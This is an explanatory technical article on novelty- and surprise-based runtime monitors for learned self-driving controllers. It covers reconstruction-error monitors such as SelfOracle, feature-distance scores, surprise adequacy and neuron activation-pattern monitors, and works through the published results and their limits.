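# Novelty and surprise signals as runtime monitors on learned self-driving controllers

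## Learned driving controllers and what a runtime monitor does

A self-driving car needs software that turns sensor readings into motion. Engineers traditionally split this job into modules, such as object detection and path planning, and wrote the rules that connect them. A learned controller replaces much or all of that chain with a neural network trained on driving data, which takes in camera images and outputs steering, speed or a planned path. The network runs the same calculations on every input, so it produces an output even for a scene unlike anything in its training data, and the car follows that output.

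A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the controller during the drive. It computes a score from the camera images, the network's internal activations or the network's output, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The alarm can trigger safer behaviour, such as slowing down, stopping, switching to a simpler controller or calling on a human. Some monitors score novelty, which is how much the current input differs from the training data, and others score surprise, which is how much events differ from a model's predictions.

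### Learning to drive from recordings

In 1989 a small network called ALVINN steered a car on public roads after learning from examples. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, described a much larger descendant, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a human drove, and a computer logged the steering command at each instant. By March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of this. They kept the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled ten frames a second, and adjusted the network's weights to shrink the mean squared error

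(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a camera image, yᵢ is the human's steering command for that image and f(xᵢ) is the network's. (The command is the inverse of the turning radius, so that driving straight comes out as zero and not as infinity.) Nobody labelled road edges or lane markings; the network picked up useful road features from the steering signal alone. On a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98% of the time, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another.

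This method is called behaviour cloning. Its main weakness is that the sum in the formula covers only images recorded while humans drove. Once the network steers, its own small errors carry the car to positions the human drivers never reached, which its training did not cover. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, describes how these errors can compound, so a low error on held-out recordings is necessary for good driving but far from sufficient. A mismatch between the training data and what the controller encounters on the road is called distribution shift.

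Bojarski and colleagues wrote that without examples of recovery, the car slowly drifts off the road. So they added images from the two side cameras, plus artificially shifted and rotated views, each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. This helps with small sideways errors but does little for changes in the world itself. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) distinguish fog or a faulty sensor, which degrade the image of a familiar scene, from familiar objects in odd arrangements, like an overturned truck. They also separate out objects that fit none of the network's categories, such as a dog crossing the road when the system was trained without dogs. A good novelty score should rise in all of these cases, but one score may not handle them equally well.

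Controllers have changed a great deal since DAVE-2, mostly in what they output. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift from direct steering commands to planners that output waypoints, points on the ground that the car should reach at set future times. VAD, a planner that appears repeatedly in monitoring research, outputs six waypoints. Vision-language-action models add a language model and can also produce text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs a short chain of reasons for a driving decision, then a path of 64 waypoints, ten per second. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that, to produce the path, a dedicated part of the network refines random noise into acceleration and curvature values. These values are then converted into the path. The networks have also grown from DAVE-2's roughly 250,000 adjustable parameters.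 Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion, and a version for use in the car has roughly 2 billion, according to an NVIDIA manager's talk in Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026).

None of this lets the controller abstain. When Bojarski and colleagues gave DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road, the network's internal features (the numbers it computes between input and output) were mostly noise in the first two layers. The remaining layers still compute a steering command from that noise, as they would for a picture of a road.

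A decade later He, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more drastic version of the test in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*. They removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model, leaving only a text prompt with the car's speed and its motion over the past three seconds. The model still produced fairly plausible paths, and its average error on recorded drives rose from 0.311 to 0.333 metres (7.1%). Text output does not by itself warn that the visual input is missing, either. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found confident driving decisions without any visual input among six open-source vision-language models.

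### Misbehaviour belongs to the vehicle

An error is easy to define for a network that reads handwritten digits, because a person can look at the digit and give the right answer. Steering has no single right answer. Several angles will get a car round the same bend, and a slightly poor one may be harmless if the next few correct it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) therefore defines misbehaviour at the level of the whole system, as the car breaking one of its driving requirements because of the network's output. Jerky steering could count under this definition, though the paper's experiments recorded collisions and departures from the road.

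The DAVE-2 team had evaluated their network in a similar way. Their simulator replayed recorded video, shifting each frame to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a six-second human intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds meant 90% autonomy. This is closed-loop testing, in which the controller's actions change what the cameras show next. Open-loop testing compares the network's outputs with a fixed recording.

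Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give quite different results for the same model. The 7.1% result above came from an open-loop test. He and colleagues also tested Impromptu-VLA in a closed-loop simulator. In one scenario, where a stationary car blocked the lane, the model slowed down when it had images but continued along its original path without them. Across all scenarios, removing the images lowered its safety score by 14.6%. This is a single model, and it collided in 76.6% of these deliberately dangerous scenarios even with its camera working, so the results warrant some caution. Still, a small average error on recordings did not mean that the model would react to a stopped car.

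Defining failure this way makes monitoring harder. The monitor has to judge from warning signs whether a crash will happen some seconds later, because the current frame contains no wrong answer to detect.

### Novelty, surprise, uncertainty and failure

Novelty measures how much the present input differs from the training data. Surprise measures how far an observation departs from a model's prediction, or how much it changes the model's probability estimates. Either can easily occur without the other. When a controller first drives through snow, every frame is novel, but after a few seconds each frame follows smoothly from the last, so a model that predicts from recent frames may produce low surprise scores. When a parked van's door swings open on a dry street like those in the training data, each frame looks ordinary by itself, but the change is still surprising.

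Model uncertainty is the part of a network's uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data. Engineers usually estimate it by comparing several versions of the network. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) outlines a method that takes little compute, which is to run the network 100 times on the same input with random neurons switched off. If 10 of the runs deviate, one may put the network's certainty at 90%. But versions trained on the same recordings can agree on the same mistake, so the estimated uncertainty can be low even when the car leaves the road.

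The failure is leaving the road, which none of the other quantities measures directly. The table shows this for novelty. Its bottom-right example comes from a DAVE-2 run in Stocco and Calzana's simulator, and the other examples are illustrations.

| | Familiar scene | Novel scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Good driving** | Sunny lap of a track from the training data; the car holds its lane | First snow on the verges; the road is still visible and the car holds its lane |
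| **Bad driving** | Ordinary bend on a clear afternoon; the car turns in late and runs onto the verge | Heavy rain at night; the car drives off the road |

A perfect novelty monitor would raise an alarm on every novel input and stay silent on every familiar one, so it would interrupt the good drive past the snow and miss the botched bend. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw on earlier work to argue that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle some novel inputs well and fail on familiar ones. They therefore split monitoring into separate jobs. One monitor checks whether the system is still inside the operating conditions its designers specified, another whether the input resembles the training data, and a third whether this particular network is likely to be wrong. Their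 test case is an aircraft finding a runway, but the split also applies to cars. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, call their own novelty score failure-agnostic because a high value means that the network's internal features are unusual and is not a probability of failure.

Real incidents can be hard to place in the table. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported. The driving was bad, but it is much less clear whether the scenes were novel to the software, since cones and closed lanes are common but every work site has its own layout.

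Engineers can specify the correct behaviour of a conventional component and check it during operation. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write such a specification for camera-based networks, and that the labelled training data stand in for it. Checking whether the current input is far from those data therefore indirectly tests whether the network has any basis for its output.

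### The monitoring loop

In each loop, the monitor takes an observation and computes a score from it. The observation is usually the latest camera frame, but it can also be the controller's internal features or its planned path. Stocco and Calzana's SelfOracle uses a second network to reconstruct the camera image and scores how much the copy differs from the original. Single frames are noisy, so SelfOracle averages the score over several recent frames before using it.

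The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold in advance from drives in nominal conditions, meaning those like the training data. They might choose the value that only 5% of scores from such drives should exceed. This requires no examples of crashes, which is a large part of the appeal, because a developer who had recordings of every dangerous situation would simply train the controller on them.

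If the score passes the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes over. In a car with a driver, the fallback may be a request to take the wheel. A driverless car needs an automatic fallback that can, if necessary, bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. The monitor and fallback have to keep pace with the controller, which in DAVE-2 ran at 30 frames per second.

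### How to tell whether a monitor works

Counts from Stocco and Calzana's experiments illustrate the usual measures. They drove DAVE-2 around simulated tracks in darkness, rain, snow and fog, conditions absent from its training data, and cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds. One version of the SelfOracle monitor raised an alarm in 149 of the 196 windows that came shortly before a collision or a departure from the road, and missed the other 47. It also raised an alarm in 304 of the 2,274 safe windows.

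The true-positive rate is the share of failures that the monitor catches, here 149 of 196, or 76%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe windows with an alarm, here 304 of 2,274, or 13.4%. In nominal conditions the false-alarm rate was lower, at 4.2%, but that is still roughly one false alarm a minute.

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. Here it is 149 out of 453, or 33%, so two alarms in three were false. This number depends heavily on how common failures are. If misbehaviour had been ten times rarer and the monitor exactly as good, precision would have dropped to about 5%. The counts also put a figure on the top-right cell of the table: 92% of these windows were safe, although the conditions were outside the training data. (The rain, snow and fog swelled and faded on a 60-second cycle, so many of the windows had only mild weather.)

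All of these values depend on the threshold, unlike AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. This monitor had a high AUROC, 0.902, even though most of its alarms were false. AUROC measures how well a score ranks windows, not how often a passenger would sit through a needless stop.

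Lead time is the time between the alarm and the misbehaviour. A correct alarm is of little use if the fallback needs longer than that to act. In their scoring, Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm only if it came more than four seconds before the crash. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 54 metres in that time. Stocco and Calzana expected prediction to become much harder as the required lead time grows.

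## Reconstruction error: can the monitor redraw what the camera sees?

SelfOracle, the monitor behind those counts, scores novelty by reconstruction error, which is the difference between the camera image and a second network's copy of it. The second network trains only on images from nominal driving, so a large error suggests that the current image is unlike them. Before SelfOracle, Richter and Roy (2017) used novelty detection in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* to return a robot to more cautious behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings.

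### Autoencoders

The network that redraws the image is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image x into a short list of numbers called the code, z = f(x). Its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image, x′ = g(z). Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make x′ as close to x as possible. A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size that DAVE-2 takes, contains 39,600 numbers. If the code holds only 25, the network cannot pass the image through unchanged. It has to rely on what the training images have in common, such as a grey road that narrows towards the horizon, and use the code for what varies, such as the direction of the next bend.

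Suppose that every training image shows a sunny road. The code never had to represent darkness and may have no setting for it. The decoder should then turn a night image into something too close to a sunny road, which makes the error large. Training does not guarantee this, because it only penalises bad copies of familiar images and does not reward the decoder for copying unfamiliar ones badly.

A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. A penalty during training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal. Nearby codes must then decode to similar images, and the codes of the training images fill one compact region.

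To compare image and copy, Stocco and Calzana, who developed SelfOracle together with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, used the pixel-wise mean squared error

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

where W and H are the width and height of the image, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel (i, j) in every channel c. A perfect copy scores zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.04 means that a typical pixel is off by about 0.2.

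### From errors to a threshold

Stocco and Calzana recorded ten laps of nominal driving on each of three tracks in Udacity's driving simulator, in both directions and with the default weather. This gave them 124,638 images from three cameras. They trained the autoencoder on these images and then computed the reconstruction error of each one.

The next step turns these errors into a threshold. The developer chooses ε, the false-alarm rate to accept in nominal conditions. One could simply look up the error that a share ε of the images exceeds. For ε = 0.05 that would work well enough, but for ε = 0.0001 only a handful of images lie beyond the threshold, or none, and the estimate becomes unreliable. So Stocco and Calzana fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, whose density is

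f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here e is the reconstruction error, the shape α and the rate β are two positive numbers, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal one. The mean is α/β. They justified the choice by assuming that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution with its own variance, in which case the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. It is only an approximation, since neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. They picked the α and β under which the recorded errors were most likely, and set the threshold at

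θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution, so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above θ.

For a variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 images, the fitted parameters were α = 15 and β = 392. These give a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038, and a standard deviation of about 0.010. The threshold is about 0.056 with ε = 0.05 and about 0.065 with ε = 0.01, so an image's reconstruction error must be about 46% above the mean to exceed the first threshold and about 70% above it to exceed the second.

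During a drive, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames and compares the average with θ. Varying k between 4 and 15 made little difference. Each prediction took about 3 milliseconds, well under the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

A technical report by Stocco and Calzana describes one such run with DAVE-2, where the threshold was 0.025. The error was 0.0137 on a sunny lap. In light rain it was 0.0267, just over the threshold, and the car no longer kept to the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night it was 0.0588, and the car left the road. An error of 0.025 would be unusually low in the gamma example above, so a threshold fitted for one autoencoder can't be reused for another.

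### Seventy-two drives in bad weather

Testing a crash predictor requires crashes, and Udacity's public recordings of real driving contain none. Stocco and Calzana therefore extended the simulator with a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and a detector for collisions and departures from the road. After each collision or departure, the simulator put the car back on the track at the next waypoint and the drive continued.

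Besides DAVE-2, they tested Epoch, a simple network with three convolutional layers, and Chauffeur, which computes its steering from the features of the last 100 images. Each controller drove two laps on each of the three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were: nominal, darkness, rain, snow, fog, and darkness combined with each of rain, snow and fog. Within a drive, the rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles per second.

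SelfOracle was scored on windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. It was supposed to raise an alarm in the window that ended 50 frames before a misbehaviour. Those 50 frames, a little over four seconds, were a reaction period in which a fallback would have time to act. The evaluation excluded the 60 frames after each misbehaviour, while the car recovered, and divided the remaining driving into safe windows. The simulator recorded 765 misbehaviours, but some followed too closely on an earlier one, which left 526 windows before misbehaviours for evaluating the autoencoders.

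All the scoring took place afterwards on the recordings. No alarm slowed a car, so the experiment does not show whether a fallback would have prevented the crashes.

### What SelfOracle predicted

The paper's headline result is that SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance. Its variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 misbehaviours (77%) across all three controllers, at ε = 0.05 and with the reaction period fixed at 50 frames. The six-second figure comes from a separate analysis with longer reaction periods.

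The 149 correct and 304 false alarms described earlier are for DAVE-2 alone at the same setting. Moving to ε = 0.01 cut the false alarms to 183 but also cut the correct ones to 107. Recall (the true-positive rate) fell from 76% to 55%, while precision rose only from 33% to 37%. The stricter threshold helped far more in nominal driving, where the false-alarm rate fell from 4.2% to 0.3%. An earlier preprint by Stocco and Calzana reported a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its own table gave 4.6% at that threshold, and the published version dropped the claim.

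Stocco and Calzana compared five networks for redrawing the image. The table combines the results for the three controllers.

| Network | AUROC | Predicted, ε = 0.05 | False alarms in changed conditions, ε = 0.05 | False alarms in nominal conditions, ε = 0.05 | Predicted, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 55.9% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
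| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Recurrent network | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% |

The simple autoencoder did about as well as the more sophisticated variational one. The recurrent network, which predicts the current frame from the preceding ones, ranked the windows almost as well as the best network but caught fewer than one misbehaviour in ten. Its threshold was evidently too high, because it raised no false alarms in nominal driving, where the setting allowed 5%.

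Stocco and Calzana took the nominal false-alarm rates as confirmation that the gamma distribution fits. That is reasonable for the first three networks at ε = 0.05 but hard to defend for the other two. Even for the variational autoencoder, the rate at ε = 0.01 was 0.2%, a fifth of the target. The measured rate is also not quite the same quantity as ε, which refers to the error of a single frame. The monitor tests an average over several frames, which fluctuates less and so triggers fewer alarms, but a window of 30 frames offers many opportunities for one. The close match at 5% may partly result from these two effects cancelling out.

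The false-alarm rates in changed conditions need more caution. Stocco and Calzana assumed that the first alarm starts the fallback, so they didn't count any further false-alarm windows directly after it. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at ε = 0.01, so none of its windows were left out, and its results cover 16,242 safe windows. The variational autoencoder's results at ε = 0.05 cover only 8,649, of which 7,622 had no alarm. If this rule explains the whole difference, the variational autoencoder was signalling an alarm in about 53% of all safe windows, compared with the reported 11.9%.

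This estimate is calculated from the published counts and does not appear in the paper. It makes the 77% less impressive, because an alarm that sounded at random 53% of the time would catch about 53% of the misbehaviours. At ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives false alarms on 31% of safe windows, with 56% of misbehaviours caught. An AUROC of 0.924 would be incompatible with these rates if it covered every window, so either it was computed with the same exclusions or some windows were removed for another reason. On this reading, the score still carries information about failures, but less than the table suggests.

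Precision also varied with the controller. Chauffeur drove better than the other two, with 121 windows before misbehaviours, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The variational autoencoder caught 81% of Chauffeur's windows, the highest share for the three controllers, but only 20% of its alarms on Chauffeur were correct. SelfOracle computes its score from the image alone, so heavy rain raises the error whether or not the controller can cope with it. A larger share of the alarms is therefore false for a controller that copes better.

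### Six seconds ahead of what?

Stocco and Calzana checked whether longer reaction periods make prediction much harder by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. For the variational autoencoder, the area was 0.32 at the standard reaction period and declined only slightly as the period grew to 60 frames, or about six seconds.

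They called this surprising and warned against relying on it. They attributed it to the injected anomalies, which were always present at a fairly high level and were designed to rise and fall smoothly. A car that slides off the road in a downpour was already driving through nearly the same downpour six seconds earlier, so the monitor may have detected the downpour rather than the coming crash. These experiments give no reason to expect any warning of a hazard that appears suddenly, like a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.

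### The comparison with DeepRoad

Stocco and Calzana also ran the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier tool for testing driving networks. DeepRoad passes each image through a network trained to classify everyday photographs, reduces the resulting features to three numbers, and measures how far these are from those of the closest training images. At ε = 0.05, the check predicted 33% of misbehaviours, compared with 77% for the variational autoencoder. Its reported false-alarm rate, 9.7%, was similar to the autoencoder's. By the estimate used above, the check was in alarm during 28% of safe windows, so at this threshold it did hardly better than chance.

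It was also slow. A prediction took about 45 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. That time grows with the number of training images, and Stocco and Calzana could use only 3,000 of theirs. They wrote their own version from the description because the original code was not public, so the gap may not be exact. Three numbers are also a very coarse summary of an image, so we can conclude little from the result about monitors that measure distances in richer features or in the controller's own features.

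### An autoencoder inside the controller

SelfOracle's autoencoder is separate from the controller, and the two may extract quite different features from the same image. *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by making the controller itself a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a camera image into 25 numbers. Training forces one of them to match the curvature of the human driver's path, and this number steers the car. The decoder uses all 25 to redraw the image. Steering was slightly worse, with a loss of about 4.4 on held-out data compared with 3.8 for an ordinary steering network of nearly the same design.

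Their novelty score also differs from the plain squared error. For each image the network draws 20 random codes from the distribution that the encoder outputs, and decodes them all. This gives every pixel p a mean and a variance over the 20 copies, and the score is

D = average over pixels of |x(p) − mean(p)| / √variance(p)

An error at a pixel where the copies agree thus counts for more than the same error where they differ.

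Amini and colleagues collected about four hours of driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and trained the network on daytime images. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training images' scores, without fitting a curve. The monitor flagged 97% of night driving frames and 100% of frames with incorrect white balance, a common fault of that camera's sensor. But the threshold also flags 5% of the training frames by construction, which at 30 frames per second means three false alarms every two seconds, unless the monitor averages over time as SelfOracle does.

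The experiment shows that the score can separate day from night and a working camera from a faulty one, which is much easier than predicting when the car will leave the road. Amini and colleagues did not test the score against driving failures, and the experiment contained no crashes. They did find some connection between steering errors and the network's uncertainty, which is a different quantity from the novelty score. Average uncertainty was about 18 times as high on the images with the worst steering predictions as on those with the best. Many of the images with the worst predictions showed the road at a sharp angle, which was rare in the training data.

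### Large areas and small hazards

The mean squared error gives every pixel the same weight. A distant pedestrian might occupy 5 by 15 pixels of a 66 by 200 image, or 0.6% of it. If the autoencoder erases the pedestrian and draws empty road instead, so that each of those pixels is off by 0.5, the mean error rises by 0.0014. In the gamma example, the gap between the average error and the looser threshold is about 0.0175, over twelve times as much. A brightness change of 0.13 across the whole image that the autoencoder fails to reproduce would close that gap by itself, even if it didn't affect the driving.

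The tests of SelfOracle could not expose this weakness very well, because darkness, rain, snow and fog all affect large parts of the image. The same is true of night driving and faulty white balance in the Boston data. The score of Amini and colleagues may make small objects even harder to detect, because it divides the error by the uncertainty. They found that the uncertain pixels clustered around other vehicles, the horizon and roadside snow, since 25 numbers cannot store such details. Errors at these pixels therefore count for less, including errors in reconstructing other vehicles.

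The second weakness is that an autoencoder that has learned to redraw edges, textures and shapes well may also redraw a novel scene well. This may be why the convolutional autoencoder in SelfOracle caught so little, since such networks are good at preserving the local layout of an image, but Stocco and Calzana did not investigate the cause.

In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021), Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang trained an autoencoder on seven of the ten handwritten digits, then tested it on the other three (2, 3 and 5) and on letters. The letters produced large reconstruction errors and were easy to flag. But 83% of the unseen digits passed as familiar, because they are made of much the same strokes as the other seven. Narrowing the code from 50 numbers to 7, together with other changes to the layers, reduced the misses to 8%.

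In a further version, Rausch and colleagues ran a digit classifier on the original and the copy instead of comparing pixels, and flagged the image if the two answers differed. This caught all 100 unseen digits, but it also flagged 20% of the familiar ones, up from 8%. The experiment is small, and the researchers found the best arrangement of layers by trying several on this same task, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. They also used no driving images. They do give a driving example of the problem, in which two pictures of pedestrians near a zebra crossing can look almost identical, although the car has to stop in one case and may continue in the other.

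*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar difficulty with collision prediction for a robot. It used a variational autoencoder to calculate how probable each image was, a measure related to reconstruction error but not identical to it. The values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably, and they were weak and often misleading indicators of collision risk. The encoder gave most of the unfamiliar images codes that were rare in training but not absent from it, and the decoder had learned to turn such codes into reasonable, familiar-looking scenes.

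McAllister and colleagues then passed the decoder's familiar-looking images to the network that predicts collisions, so that an unusual image would make the prediction uncertain only if the parts relevant to collisions had changed. This step improved the balance between the time the robot could drive by itself and the share of impending crashes it avoided for four standard types of neural network.

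## Distance from the training data in the network's internal features

Reconstruction error counts every pixel, whether or not it matters for driving. A monitor can avoid this by comparing images through a network's internal features. The late layers of a trained controller reduce an image to perhaps a hundred numbers, from which the network computes its steering command. Different clouds should barely change these numbers, while a missing road edge should change them a lot. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, since the controller already computes them for every frame. They also depend on the particular controller, unlike SelfOracle's score.

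Engineers build this kind of monitor by running the training images through the network and recording the resulting features. During the drive, the monitor scores how far the current features are from the recorded ones. Advani and colleagues audited such monitors in 2026.

### Measuring the distance

Let z be the list of features for the current image and μ the average over the training images. The ordinary Euclidean distance between them treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how the training features vary:

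D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. Its inverse shrinks differences in directions where the training images vary a lot and enlarges them where the images hardly vary.

Suppose a network has only two features, the bend of the left lane marking and the bend of the right, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The markings nearly always bend together, so the features have a correlation of 0.9. For feature values a and b, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

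| Scene | Features (a, b) | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Markings that spread apart at roadworks | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The sharp bend is twice as novel as the roadworks by Euclidean distance, but the roadworks are more than twice as novel as the bend by Mahalanobis distance. The two markings at the roadworks bend in opposite directions, which almost never happens in the training data, although neither marking is unusual by itself.

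Both distances assume a single centre. If the training data come from motorways and city streets, the features may form two clusters, with the average somewhere in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture gives each cluster k its own weight πₖ, mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and the score is the negative log likelihood

S(z) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

where the sum runs over the clusters and N is the normal density. With only one cluster, S equals D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks scenes exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

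The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from z to the k-th closest training image, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Choosing k above 1 stops a single odd training image from making a scene look familiar. The monitor has to store the training features and search them for every frame, which is partly why the DeepRoad check was so slow.

Dario and colleagues note that most detectors of these kinds were designed for image classifiers, and very few exist even for object detection. A steering network has no classes, so some of these methods do not apply to it.

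### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed two scores for choosing images to test a network before deployment. These are novelty scores despite the name, because they compare the network's activations for one image with those for the training images.

The likelihood-based version places a small bell curve K on the activations of each of the n training images and takes the negative logarithm of the average height at the new image:

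LSA(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) ]

where α(x) is the list of activations in one chosen layer. This resembles a Gaussian mixture with one component per training image.

The distance-based version works only for classifiers. It measures the distance from x to the nearest training image that the network puts in the same class, then the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in another class. The score is the first distance divided by the second. Kim and colleagues did not use it for steering, because without class boundaries there is no second distance.

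They tested the likelihood version on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur with recorded images. They divided the range of scores for DAVE-2 into 1,000 bins and counted how many bins the images filled. The 5,614 ordinary test images filled 30%. Adding 700 images with a black rectangle over part of the view raised this to 42%, and another 700 with several rectangles made no difference. Then 700 images with altered lighting raised it to 76%. The score evidently responds to lighting, but filling more bins doesn't show that it predicts errors. Neither controller drove a car in these tests.

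### On-off patterns

Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, so each image switches some neurons on and leaves the others off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these patterns. After training, it records the pattern in a late layer for every training image that the network classified correctly, in a separate set for each class. During operation, it raises a warning if the current pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class.

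An exact match is too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which represents large sets compactly and keeps lookup fast, but in practice handles only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the neurons with the most influence on the output.

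The monitor was tested on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. In the traffic-sign test, it covered only the stop-sign class and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Images | γ | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
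| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger γ makes the warnings rarer and more often correct, but the monitor also misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Multiplying the two percentages in each row and dividing by this error rate shows that the monitor caught about 69% of the errors with γ at 0 and about 16% with γ at 2.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means the pattern is absent from the stored set, and argue that this would make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. However, a warning does not guarantee that the network has made an error. Even in the best result, the network had classified almost half of the flagged signs correctly. The test images resembled the training images, so the experiment measures how well the monitor finds errors in familiar conditions, not how it responds to novel ones. Cheng and colleagues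 also applied the method to a network that picks out the car ahead on a motorway, but gave no results for it.

An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds, so values of 0.1 and 50 look the same. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends the method by using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls into, and adds a version that tolerates small changes to the input. However, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the number of differing bits then no longer has a physical meaning. If the intervals are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one although they are further apart.

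### A learned similarity between camera images

The features can come from a network separate from the controller. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trained such a network to tell every training image apart from all the others, treating each as its own class. This requires no labels, and images that look alike end up with similar features.

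The network turns each image into 128 numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1. Every image thus becomes a point v on a sphere. Ranjbar and colleagues fitted a von Mises-Fisher distribution to these points, which is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

φ(v) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀv)

Here μ is the average direction, κ controls how tightly the points cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability one. Since κ is the same for every image, the ranking depends only on μᵀv, the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the average direction. An image counts as novel if that angle is large.

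The network was trained on 12,454 clear daytime images from BDD100k, a collection of American driving images, and tested on whether it could distinguish other conditions from new clear daytime images. Its AUROC was 0.757 for rain, 0.690 for dusk and dawn, and 0.804 for night. A convolutional autoencoder scored 0.612, 0.640 and 0.780. The network's advantage over the autoencoder was largest for rain, which changes the overall brightness less than night does. Some labels were wrong or ambiguous, so no method could have separated the groups perfectly.

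Ranjbar and colleagues also trained a network on 4,571 images without pedestrians and treated pedestrians as the novelty. The AUROC was 0.726 and rose to 0.792 when they added neighbouring frames and the driver's actions. The network may have recognised the kind of street rather than the person, because pedestrians mostly appear on city streets and drivers behave differently near them. The result therefore may not show progress on the small hazards that reconstruction error tends to miss.

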